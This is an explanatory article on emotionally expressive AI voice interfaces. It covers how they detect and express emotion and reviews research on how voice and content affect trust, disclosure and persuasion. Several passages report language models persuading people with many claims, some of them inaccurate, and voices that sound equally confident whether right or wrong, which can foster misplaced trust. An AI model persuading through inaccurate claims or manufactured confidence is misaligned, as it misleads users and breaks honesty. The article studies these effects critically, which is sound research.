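# Emotionally expressive voice interfaces: their effect on trust, disclosure and persuasion, and the science and law of inferring emotion

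## How a voice interface expresses and detects emotion

An expressive voice interface is a computer system that converses in speech and varies its tone, timing and non-verbal sounds so as to seem to show emotion. The best-known examples are the voice modes of general AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but companies also put the technology into cars, customer-service lines and language tutors. Its use is widespread. OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), counted more than 150 million people a week who talk to ChatGPT through its Voice and Dictation features. (Dictation only turns speech into text, so the number who hold spoken conversations is presumably smaller.)

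People disagree about how an emotionally expressive voice affects listeners. Some think it makes them less guarded. Others think listeners respond almost entirely to the words, and still others think an expressive voice simply makes the service better. Testing any of these views requires some vocabulary and a basic understanding of how these interfaces work.

### What tone carries

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, pace, rhythm and pauses of speech, as distinct from its words. Non-verbal sounds are laughter, sighs, breaths and hesitations such as "um".

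*Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) advertises a speech synthesiser from the company ElevenLabs with two readings of the sentence "I need you to stay calm". A doctor says it gently to a frightened patient, in a low, slow voice, and a game character shouts it to his squad before a battle. A third speaker, not in the advertisement, could say it with a sigh during a quarrel, as a reproach. The transcript would be the same in all three cases.

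Anger, joy and fear tend to make speech louder, faster and higher, with a wider range of pitch, while sadness makes it slower and lower, according to O'Shaughnessy (2025), in *Review of Automatic Estimation of Emotions in Speech*. Anger and joy therefore sound similar in many ways. Researchers describe emotions by their arousal (how activated or calm a state is) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is). Some add a third scale, dominance, to separate anger from fear, which are both unpleasant and highly activated. Sound is a better guide than words to arousal, though perhaps not to valence, where words may be better. Tone alone is therefore stronger evidence that a speaker is worked up than of whether the speaker is delighted or furious.

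The same cues can make synthetic speech sound emotional. In the listening tests that O'Shaughnessy reviews, people heard synthetic speech as fearful when it was high-pitched or fast, and as sad when it was slow, breathy and had a narrow pitch range. The recordings had perceived emotion, which is what listeners judge a speaker to feel, but no felt emotion, which is what a speaker actually feels.

### From a chain of models to a single model

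The original ChatGPT Voice passed each exchange through three programs. Speech recognition transcribed what the user said, a language model generated a reply from the transcript, and speech synthesis read the reply aloud. The first step lost the user's tone, because a plain transcript doesn't record it. "I'm fine" is transcribed the same way whether the user sounds cheerful or close to tears, so a language model that receives only text cannot distinguish the two.

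Speech recognition loses emotional cues largely because it is meant to return the same text for a whisper and a shout. It mostly needs to track the shape of the vocal tract, which distinguishes one speech sound from another, whereas emotion shows up more in intonation and in qualities such as breathiness. O'Shaughnessy points out that speech software also tends to analyse sound in slices of 10 to 30 milliseconds, while a pattern of intonation takes hundreds of milliseconds. More expression is lost when the system replies, because the synthesiser has to guess from the written text how somebody would say it. OpenAI adds in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) that every handover between components takes time and can disrupt the rhythm of the conversation.

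Engineers can add emotion detection and expression to a voice interface built as a chain of separate models. To detect emotion, they can run speech emotion recognition, which is software that assigns emotion labels or scores to a recording of a voice, and pass the label to the language model along with the transcript. However, a label such as "sad" leaves out much of what a voice conveys. To express emotion, they can use an expressive synthesiser such as Eleven v4, which bases its delivery on the text.

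A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without first converting the speech to text. Typically, the system encodes the incoming sound as a series of numerical codes, each representing a very short stretch of audio. The network generates a reply piece by piece in the same kind of code, and a decoder turns it back into sound. Pitch, pace and laughter can survive the encoding, so they can influence the reply. Because the network generates sound instead of text, it controls both which words are spoken and how they sound.

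Google's speech-to-speech translator works across more than 70 languages and, according to Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*, keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. A translator that passed only plain text between its stages would lose these features, because plain text doesn't record them.

OpenAI brought this design to ChatGPT in 2024 with GPT-4o, a single neural network that takes in and produces text, images and sound. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model responds to speech in as little as 232 milliseconds, and in 320 on average, which is close to the gap people leave between turns in conversation.

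Although GPT-4o's voice mode was fast, it still worked in turns and relied on silence to tell when the user had finished, so a short pause or a passing noise could make it start talking too early, as OpenAI later acknowledged. Being interrupted is worse when someone hesitates before saying something difficult than when they ask about the weather, because the hesitation is part of what they are communicating.

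GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen while it speaks. It chooses many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool, and it can say "mhmm" while the user is still talking. It sends harder questions to a separate reasoning model and meanwhile keeps the conversation going.

The reason for that split is that reasoning takes time. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Google launched in March 2026, on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning problems. At its highest thinking setting the model scored 95.9% and took 2.98 seconds to respond, as reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*. At the lowest setting the delay fell to 0.96 seconds and the score to 70.5%. (OpenAI's 320 milliseconds is the company's own figure for a different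 model, so the two do not compare directly.)

Delegation also brings back part of the old chain. In the version of GPT-Live that OpenAI sells to developers, the voice model can delegate questions to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra. The user's tone can still affect how the answer sounds, but it presumably affects the reasoning behind the answer only if the voice model describes that tone in words.

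### What the voice products of late 2026 do

Several companies have updated their voice models since the summer. OpenAI has already followed GPT-Live-1 with GPT-Live-1.1, according to the list of system cards on its *Deployment safety* page. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presented the two models on September 15 as Google's most advanced for live dialogue. The Extended Thinking version runs the Gemini Live assistant and also works in Gmail and the note-taking app Keep (Li, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*). In October xAI released a real-time speech model for Tesla cars and Starlink's customer support (GadgetBond, 2026, *xAI launches Grok Voice 3.0 with faster real-time AI conversations*).

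Voice interfaces now commonly let developers or users adjust how expressive the speech sounds. Developers set the tone, pace and conversational style of GPT-Live-1 through the system prompt, the written instructions they give the model. Users of Gemini Live can ask it aloud to speed up or use a Cockney accent (Sun, 2025, *5 ways to have more natural conversations with Gemini*). ElevenLabs reports that about 75% of listeners in blind comparisons preferred its own synthesiser, Eleven v4, to competing ones, but this figure measures preference, not trust.

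Voice products handle interruption differently. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* explains that Gemini uses voice activity detection. When the software detects the user speaking, it cancels its reply, and the session history keeps only the part already sent. GPT-Live processes the user's speech and its own together, so it doesn't need to treat every sound as an attempt to take a turn. The language-learning company Speak told OpenAI that GPT-Live-1 interrupted its learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems did.

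Laughter is harder to pin down from what the companies publish. OpenAI invites people who try GPT-Live-1 to laugh, hesitate and talk briefly to someone nearby, and then carry on. That is a promise to cope with the user's laughter. Neither of the two GPT-Live announcements lists laughter among the sounds the model makes itself; they mention small acknowledgements such as "mhmm", "yeah" and "got it". (Experimenters have tested synthetic laughter on listeners directly, with other systems.)

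Google is the most explicit about adapting to the user's tone. It offers developers a feature called "affective dialog", which adjusts the style and tone of the reply to the expression in the user's voice. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists it as a key feature of the service, which the company proposes for shopping assistants, health companions and wealth management advisers. In those settings, a listener who misplaces their trust could lose money or harm their health.

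### Sounding emotional, detecting emotion and adapting to it

Advertising tends to treat expressing emotion, detecting it and adapting to it as one ability, but a product can do one without the others. Eleven v4 sounds emotional, but it is a synthesiser that reads out text, so it has no user's voice to respond to. A program that scores recorded calls for anger tries to detect emotion but doesn't speak. A system adapts when it changes its behaviour because of how the user sounds.

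Google's documentation shows that expressing emotion and detecting it are separable. Developers have to turn on affective dialog, but Gemini speaks in a natural-sounding voice with or without it. In April 2026 Google listed the feature as supported on one live model and unsupported on another, apparently the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Yet in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Schaeff had announced that model as better at understanding tone, emphasis and intent. In the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes GPT-Live as adapting to pauses, interruptions and changes of pace. The company advertises no separate feature for reading emotion.

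Affect detection means estimating a user's emotional state during an interaction, from the voice or from other signals. In a chain with an emotion classifier, this happens at an identifiable step. A speech-to-speech model may have no such step. The network might respond to a shaky voice more softly because its training favoured that response, without ever producing the label "afraid". Laws that regulate the inferring of emotion have to address this possibility. Even when a system does estimate emotion, its estimates could match listeners' judgements perfectly and still be wrong about what the speaker felt.

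### What researchers measure

Trust is the belief that a system is dependable. Researchers usually measure it by asking participants to rate statements such as "I could count on this assistant" from 1 to 7 and averaging each person's ratings. Reliance is acting on what the system says. It doesn't always match trust, since a person in a hurry may follow advice from a system they would rate poorly.

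One common measure of reliance asks participants for an estimate, lets them hear the system's advice, and asks again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often people follow the advice.

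Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual reliability, and overtrust is trust above the level that reliability warrants. To measure calibration, experimenters have to know when the system is right. They can compare how people respond to a reliable version and an unreliable one, or to right and wrong answers from the same version. Suppose participants follow 90% of a system's correct answers and 85% of its wrong ones. They rely on it heavily but barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a warmer voice raised both figures to 95%, experimenters who measured only reliance would report a success, although participants would be following more of the wrong answers.

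Disclosure is revealing personal information about oneself. ("AI disclosure" is a separate term for telling people that they are dealing with an AI.) The crudest measure of disclosure is the number of words a participant produces. Better measures are the number of personal topics the participant raises, or raters' scores of how intimate the content is. Word counts are especially misleading for voice interfaces because most people speak faster than they type and can easily produce more words without revealing more.

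Persuasion means changing what people think or do through communication. Researchers usually measure it by how far opinions shift. Participants rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. If their ratings rise by 6 points while those of a comparison group that discussed something else rise by 1, the effect is 5 points. Researchers who study behaviour instead measure what people choose, buy or donate.

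Manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's judgement, and opinion scales don't measure that. A sound argument and a feigned sob might each shift someone's opinion by 5 points. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine how the system influenced the person, for example whether it invented urgency or played on guilt, and whether people would still accept the influence once they understood how it worked.

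Many researchers also study anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. They usually measure it by questionnaire too, and often suggest that it explains how a humanlike voice affects the other outcomes.

### Why the voice is hard to separate from the words

The obvious way to test whether a warm voice increases trust is to give two groups the same assistant with different voices. This is difficult with a current voice model such as GPT-Live-1, which takes both its tone and its conversational style from the same system prompt. A prompt that asks for warmth may soften the voice, but the model may also say "that sounds really hard" where the neutral version would have gone straight to the answer. If the warm group then trusts the assistant more, the experimenter can't tell whether the softer voice or the sympathetic words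 caused it.

Conversation makes the problem worse because users also change how they speak. In a testimonial that OpenAI published, Yelp's chief technology officer said that callers spoke in fuller, more natural sentences when GPT-Live-1 answered the phone. Fuller questions get different answers, so two conversations that began identically may soon have little text in common. The user's tone can also change the model's responses, and affective dialog is designed to make this happen. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o largely on synthetic speech and cautioned that real variation in intonation and valence could lead to different behaviour.

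Company safety tests can have the reverse problem of assessing the words but not the voice. In most of its GPT-4o evaluations, OpenAI scored only the text of what the model said. It also restricted erotic and violent speech, on the grounds that such content may be "more evocative or harmful" aloud than in writing, but the filter it used checked a transcript of the user's request.

Experimenters can keep the words constant by using recordings instead of live conversation. They write a script, synthesise it once in a flat voice and once in an expressive one, and play each version to a different group. Current tools make this easy, but they also make it easy to change more than the expressiveness. One synthesiser in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Audio* range lets users adjust accent, age, pitch and texture, and a voice tuned for warmth may also sound younger or foreign. A slower delivery gives listeners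 more time to think. Emphasis can even alter the message, as when stressing "you" in "I need *you* to stay calm" singles out the listener. Participants also cannot interrupt a recording or confide in it, so the results may not carry over to talking with a voice interface.

Comparing a voice assistant with a text chatbot is easier to arrange, but the results are harder to interpret because the groups differ in whether they speak or type, whether they listen or read, and whether anyone nearby can overhear.

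A reasonable compromise is to have one text model write every reply, under the same instructions for both groups, and to vary only the synthesiser. The replies will still diverge as users say different things, but neither assistant is told to choose kinder words, and the experimenters can compare the transcripts afterwards. In this older chained design, the text model doesn't receive the user's tone, so the experiment can test a voice that sounds emotional but not one that adapts to how the user sounds.

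## The view that a humanlike voice lowers people's guard

People who think that a humanlike voice lowers listeners' guard worry that listeners will be less likely to check what it tells them. For example, someone who asks an AI assistant whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets may look the answer up elsewhere if it appears as text, but may take the pill without checking if a calm voice gives the same answer.

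On this view, a voice signals that there is a mind behind the words, and people trust that mind as they would another person instead of checking whether the words are true. This can happen even to intelligent listeners who know the voice is software. For nearly all of human history, anything that spoke in sentences was a person, so it made sense to respond socially to a voice, and people may keep that habit with software.

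### Treating computers as people

Much of the theory comes from Reeves and Nass, two communication researchers at Stanford University. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they concluded from a long series of experiments that people treat computers, televisions and new media as real people and places. According to the part about computers, which became known as "computers are social actors", people apply social rules to computers without deciding to, and often while denying that they do. Reeves and Nass argue that this happens because the human brain has not evolved fast enough to keep up with modern media.

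Nass and his colleagues tested the idea by checking whether people are polite to a computer. People will probably judge a lesson more kindly if the teacher asks for their opinion than if a stranger does. So the researchers had 30 people use a computer that spoke aloud and showed only answer buttons on its screen. It taught them a lesson, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated its performance on that same computer, some on a different computer and some on paper. Those who used the same computer gave it better marks. The researchers had chosen experienced computer users, who insisted that they had not been polite to a machine.

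A text-only version of the experiment, also with 30 people, produced the same pattern of politeness toward the computer, so the experiment supports the case against voices less than it first appears to.

Lee and Nass, in *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech* (2004), came closer to isolating the effect of the voice. Participants listened to reviews of a book, read either by five different synthetic voices or by a single one. Both groups heard the same number of reviews, but the group with five voices rated the book higher. Recommendations from five people are better evidence than one person's recommendation repeated five times, but using more synthetic voices doesn't add reviewers. Participants may have reasonably assumed that each voice stood for a different reviewer, and each study had only 40 participants. Still, the choice of voices affected their opinion of the book without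 giving them any information about it.

In a 2000 review of such experiments in the *Journal of Social Issues*, Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism cannot explain the results. On their account, a few social cues trigger a well-practised habit, which people follow without thinking, not because they have concluded that the computer has feelings and decided to spare them.

If Nass and Moon are right, a listener can go straight from hearing a voice to behaving socially, without believing the machine has a mind. A reminder that "you are talking to an AI" might then correct a false belief but may do little to change a habit that never depended on that belief.

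### Hearing a mind in a voice

Other psychologists have found that hearing a voice changes what people believe about the speaker's mind. In *The Sound of Intellect* (2015), Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley studied job candidates who gave short spoken pitches. Evaluators judged the candidates more intelligent, thoughtful and rational when they heard a pitch than when they read a transcript of it or a pitch the candidate had written. Adding video did not raise the ratings of intellect, so the voice seems to have been responsible.

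*Mistaking Minds and Machines* (Schroeder and Epley, 2016) tested whether hearing a text affects people's guesses about who or what wrote it. Participants either read a text or heard a professional actor read it aloud, then guessed whether a human or a computer had created it. Those who heard it were more likely to guess a human, even when a computer had written the words. This resembles giving a chatbot's text a voice, except that the voice in the study was human and the participants didn't know what had written the text, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT knows it is a computer.

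The effect also appears when people are least inclined to judge a speaker generously. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, filmed six people explaining their strong opinions on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. Nearly 300 others watched one of the films, listened to its soundtrack or read a transcript, then rated the speaker on a standard measure of how human somebody seems. Half of the items concern thought (such as "rational and logical") and half feeling and warmth. Each is rated from −3 (much less than the average person) to 3 (much more).

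Among the 178 participants who disagreed with the speaker or were neutral, readers rated the speaker an average of 0.06 on the items about thought and 0.27 on those about feeling. Listeners averaged 0.63 and 0.71, and those who watched video averaged 0.82 on both. Among participants who already agreed with the speaker, readers and listeners showed no consistent difference, as listeners rated the speaker slightly higher on thought but slightly lower on feeling.

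Schroeder and colleagues see this as good news for political argument, since people may despise their opponents less if they hear them. That is partly because the opponents really had thought about abortion or the war, so listeners who found them thoughtful were right, and the readers may have misjudged them. Inferring thought from a voice is much less safe with a voice interface. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a slower pace or a pause may convey analytical reasoning, but a speech-to-speech model generates its pauses along with its other sounds. A pause before the answer about ibuprofen doesn't show that the model checked anything.

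Listeners can find a speaker thoughtful without believing what the speaker says. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*, Schroeder said only that preliminary evidence from one of the studies suggests the medium may affect how persuasive an opinion is.

### Persuading by tone

Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, tested persuasion directly while keeping the words constant. Speakers read a favourable review aloud twice, once as they normally would and once to persuade a listener. They could use their voices however they liked, and those who succeeded in persuading entered a draw for a $50 gift card. Each listener then heard one recording.

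In the first two experiments, the review was a script about a television. In the later experiments, speakers wrote their own reviews of a short task in which they guessed emotions from pictures of faces. Listeners rated the television or the task from 1 to 7, except in the last experiment, where they chose between the task and an alternative.

| What the speaker recommended | Listeners | After the ordinary reading | After the persuasive reading |
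|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 713 | 5.01 | 5.17 |
| Television, with some speakers admitting that they wanted to convince | 1,104 | 4.78 | 4.98 |
| Task | 1,086 | 4.51 | 4.86 |
| Task, with a real choice | 1,313 | 76% chose it | 81% chose it |

The effects are small. In the first three experiments, the gap between listeners who heard persuasive readings and those who heard ordinary ones was 0.15, 0.18 and 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings are spread). This means the average listener to a persuasive reading is more favourable than roughly 56% to 61% of those who heard the ordinary one. Small effects can still matter to a company that talks to millions of people. The persuasive tone also did better than persuasive writing. When Van Zant and Berger asked some speakers in the third experiment to write their reviews persuasively, it had no significant effect on listeners.

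Van Zant and Berger found that a persuasive tone can work even when listeners notice the attempt to persuade them. In the first experiment, they told some listeners that the manufacturer had paid for the review. In the second, some speakers said they wanted to convince the listener to buy. Both disclosures made people like the television less, but neither detectably weakened the effect of tone. In the last two experiments, listeners to the persuasive readings were more likely to say that the speaker was trying to persuade them, but the tone still worked.

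Van Zant and Berger attribute the effect to confidence. Speakers who were trying to persuade sounded surer of themselves in all four experiments. In the last one, this led listeners to infer that the speaker really liked the task, and that inference helped to explain the listeners' choice. The speakers' sincerity rating also rose, from 5.10 to 5.61 out of 7. But Van Zant and Berger measured sincerity only in that experiment, which used recordings of two speakers, selected partly for how they varied their volume. The finding about confidence is therefore much better established than the one about sincerity.

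Van Zant and Berger also analysed the recordings and found that people trying to persuade spoke louder, varied their volume more and raised their pitch. Listeners' attitudes correlated with the volume and its variation but not with the pitch. Because leaning towards a microphone also makes a recording louder, they repeated the recordings with 44 new speakers wearing clip-on microphones. Speakers were still louder when trying to persuade, by an average of one decibel.

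Volume explains only a little of the persuasion, however. When Van Zant and Berger adjusted for both volume measures, the standardised effect of a persuasive reading on attitudes fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Most of the effect must have come from parts of the delivery that these measures miss, so a developer probably couldn't reproduce it in a synthetic voice just by raising the volume.

### From human speakers to voice interfaces

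These studies are good evidence that a voice signals a mind, at least when the voice is human. How far a synthetic voice does the same probably depends on how expressive it is. Schroeder and colleagues' fourth experiment compared human and computer-generated voices to find out which features of speech convey mental capacities. Current voice products offer varied pitch, and Van Zant and Berger cite Schroeder and Epley's earlier work as evidence that more varied pitch makes a speaker seem more mindful.

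The evidence that people extend social trust to a speaker who seems to have a mind is more indirect. Schroeder and colleagues measured how human a speaker seemed, not whether listeners would rely on that speaker. Van Zant and Berger's listeners found speakers more likable and more knowledgeable in the persuasive readings, and more of them took the recommendation. But the same people gave both readings aloud, so the study compared two ways of speaking rather than a speaker with a mind and one without.

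Van Zant and Berger's explanation is also hard to apply to a machine. Their listeners reasoned, in effect, "she sounds sure, so she must really like it", which makes sense if the speaker is able to like things. A user who remembers that the assistant has never watched television may discount its enthusiasm, which should shrink the effect. But if Nass and Moon are right about habit, the user may respond to the enthusiasm anyway.

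That second possibility would be worse with a machine than with a person. Van Zant and Berger argue that listeners give a confident tone the benefit of the doubt because people generally regard tone as spontaneous and hard to control. That assumption is usually reasonable for human speakers, though actors can control their tone. But developers can set a voice interface's tone with a written instruction, and it can sound equally confident whether its answer is right or wrong.

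None of these experiments tested whether trust replaces checking. Van Zant and Berger asked for opinions about a television and a choice between two tasks, so there was no correct answer for listeners to miss. They mention earlier research in which people scrutinised the arguments of confident speakers less closely, but they leave open whether that happened in their own experiments. (Researchers have since run trust experiments with synthetic voices.)

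OpenAI nevertheless applied nearly all of this argument to its own product, although it had a commercial reason to play it down. In its August 2024 safety report for GPT-4o, the company noted that language models state falsehoods and that people may trust them anyway. It warned that a humanlike, high-fidelity voice may make this worse, "leading to increasingly miscalibrated trust".

During early testing, OpenAI also noticed some people using language that suggested they might be forming a connection with the model, such as "This is our last day together." These remarks seemed benign to the company, but it wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. Users might come to need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. They might also carry habits over to conversations with other people, such as interrupting, which GPT-4o lets them do whenever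 they like. OpenAI also thought a model that remembers personal details and completes tasks could encourage dependence.

As evidence, the testers' remarks are thin. OpenAI doesn't report how many people said such things, or whether people who typed to the model said them too. A tester whose contract ended on Friday might have made the remark as a joke. And even a sincere goodbye is evidence of attachment, which is a different matter from believing what the model says about ibuprofen. (OpenAI tested the model's persuasiveness separately.)

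### Whether people get used to it

Sceptics can reply that the habit Nass described should fade with familiarity. Talking computers were a novelty in the 1990s, but many people now hear one every day. They have already learnt to ignore recorded messages while on hold, and perhaps they will learn to hear an expressive assistant as ordinary software.

Some evidence supports this view. In 1997 Nass and two colleagues reported that people who took lessons from a talking computer applied gender stereotypes to it, rating a female-voiced computer as more knowledgeable about love and relationships and a male-voiced one as more knowledgeable about computers. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis ran a modern version with 85 students, using a tutoring app and synthetic voices from Amazon. The gender of the voice made no difference to the students' ratings.

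However, the same students rated voices with a Spanish accent as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than voices with an American accent. They remembered the facts about equally well with either accent, so poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation. They seem to have applied a prejudice about people to software, much as Nass would have predicted. Perhaps gender stereotypes have weakened since 1997 while people's readiness to treat computers socially has not, but it is hard to tell from one small group of students.

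Defenders of the view can also point out that Nass deliberately recruited experienced computer users for the politeness experiment. But in the 1990s even experts had little experience with talking computers, which weakens this reply.

A better reply is that the voices keep changing. Somebody who has learnt to discount a flat synthetic voice has had no practice with one that says "mhmm" at the right moment and lowers its tone when they sound upset. People might still get used to each new generation of voices, so that its effect is strong for a while and then weakens. But if people treat a voice interface as a social partner, familiarity may make them less guarded, since friends usually trust each other more after a year than after an hour.

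## The view that content persuades and voice adds little

Sceptics think that persuasion depends almost entirely on the words. Suppose someone takes ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets because a voice assistant told them it was safe. On this view, the assistant probably convinced them by giving three plausible reasons, which would also have convinced them in writing.

The best evidence for this view comes from text chatbots, which persuade people very well without a voice. For some years they seemed only about as persuasive as humans. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found the same in seven studies of language models. But their search ended in May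 2025, and the newest model they included was Claude 3.7. More recent models are more persuasive, and researchers now have some idea why.

### Persuading with facts

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political position in writing with one of 19 language models. The researchers measured persuasion in the usual way, by how much further participants' agreement shifted, on a scale from 0 to 100, than that of a comparison group. They gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The plainest was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others prescribed a technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values.

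The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Appealing to moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. When they compared the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, rising to 75% among models that AI companies had fine-tuned themselves. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about fact-filled conversations could be partly responsible.

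Overall, 81% of the checkable claims were accurate, but the instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. However, when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. They suspect that the false claims are a by-product of producing so many claims, not the reason people change their minds.

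Facts also seem to matter in elections. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study in the United States, Canada and Poland in which conversations with an AI changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video adverts do. Relevant facts and evidence were again what persuaded people. Video adverts have voices, music and faces, so the result is some evidence against the view that delivery matters most.

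### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 participants. Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued about British policy, and the researchers again measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 100.

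| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions (points) | How much further AI moved them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

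Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers restricted it to about the debaters' speed and length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. With the restrictions, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way). People talked with the restricted AI for as many turns as before, so shorter conversations don't explain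 the lost advantage.

The obvious explanation is that the restriction left less room for facts. The AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learnt less, by nearly 12 points out of 100 in both cases. They also rated it as 7.5 points *more* humanlike. People who fear humanlike voices might have expected a more humanlike partner to be more persuasive, but this one was less so. (It seemed more human because it wrote short messages slowly, however, which is different from laughing or sounding sympathetic.)

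The number of claims can't fully explain persuasion. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a total of only four or five per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or presented them more skilfully. Extra claims also seem to matter less when there are already many. The unrestricted AI made about 25 more claims than the restricted one and gained 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per extra claim.

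These results may also mean that people count reasons instead of weighing them, which Hackenburg and colleagues can't rule out. Their participants were bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's information that was wrong was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. So even if the sceptics are right about the voice, people aren't necessarily wary, because a long list of facts may also lower their guard.

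### What a speed limit means for speech

A chatbot can write 294 words in under a second, but speaking them would take about two minutes at 150 words a minute, a fairly ordinary pace. The written conversations typically had six turns and lasted 14 minutes, so an AI that spoke every reply in full would talk for about 12 of those minutes. Most people would interrupt, and a sensible developer would shorten the replies. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, moving a chatbot from text to speech should make it less persuasive, unless the voice makes up for the lost claims.

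The restricted AI isn't a good model of a voice interface, though, because it delivered about 35 words a minute, the speed of someone typing, and speech is roughly four times faster. A voice interface would probably fall between the restricted AI and the unrestricted one.

Human persuaders would gain from switching from text to voice, because people speak faster than they type. A debater and an AI that both speak at 150 words a minute can fit in the same amount of information, and the AI's remaining advantage would be that it can recall facts without preparation. This is an inference from experiments with text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) does include spoken conversations in which an AI changed people's minds, but only 24 people took part, and they could read a transcript as they listened.

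### Video and sympathetic listening

Two studies of human persuaders come closer to separating delivery from content. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, used 72 clips from political adverts and popular videos about Covid-19. For each message, their 7,609 American participants watched the clip, read a detailed transcript or saw nothing. The transcript also described the important visuals, so viewers and readers received much the same information.

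Video changed attitudes more than text did, by 0.08 standard deviations for the adverts and 0.11 for the Covid clips, so the average viewer agreed with the message more than about 53% of readers did for the adverts and 54% for the Covid clips. Video also adds faces and pictures, so the voice alone may well add less.

But reading the transcript also had only a small effect, moving attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations for the adverts and 0.14 for the Covid clips compared with seeing nothing. Video therefore roughly doubled the effect of the adverts, and Wittenberg and colleagues estimate that as much as half of video's persuasive effect comes from something other than information. "Voice adds little" is a fair description of the size of the shift in opinion, but not of its share of the total effect, at least for short adverts. A chatbot that argues in text for 14 minutes has a much larger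 effect, so the same gain would be a smaller share of it.

The second study, *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people are easier to persuade when they feel heard. Trained canvassers held roughly ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened to the participant's opinions attentively and without judgment.

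Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025) reports that a canvasser's story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and that the change was still there five weeks later. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser and consider the conversation more carefully, but the story was just as persuasive without it. The paper concludes that what people say may matter more for persuasion than how they say it.

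That conclusion counts against the idea that a sympathetic voice persuades by making the listener like the speaker, because people in this study liked the speaker more but were no more persuaded. However, every participant could see and hear a person, so the study compares two ways of behaving in a conversation and can't test what a voice adds to text. It supports the claim that words matter more than manner, but not the narrower claim that people are persuaded by the number of facts, because the content that worked was one person's story.

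### Objections

One objection is that nearly all of this evidence concerns politics, where people expect arguments. However, in the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7p, and the AI raised them by 21p, again in writing.

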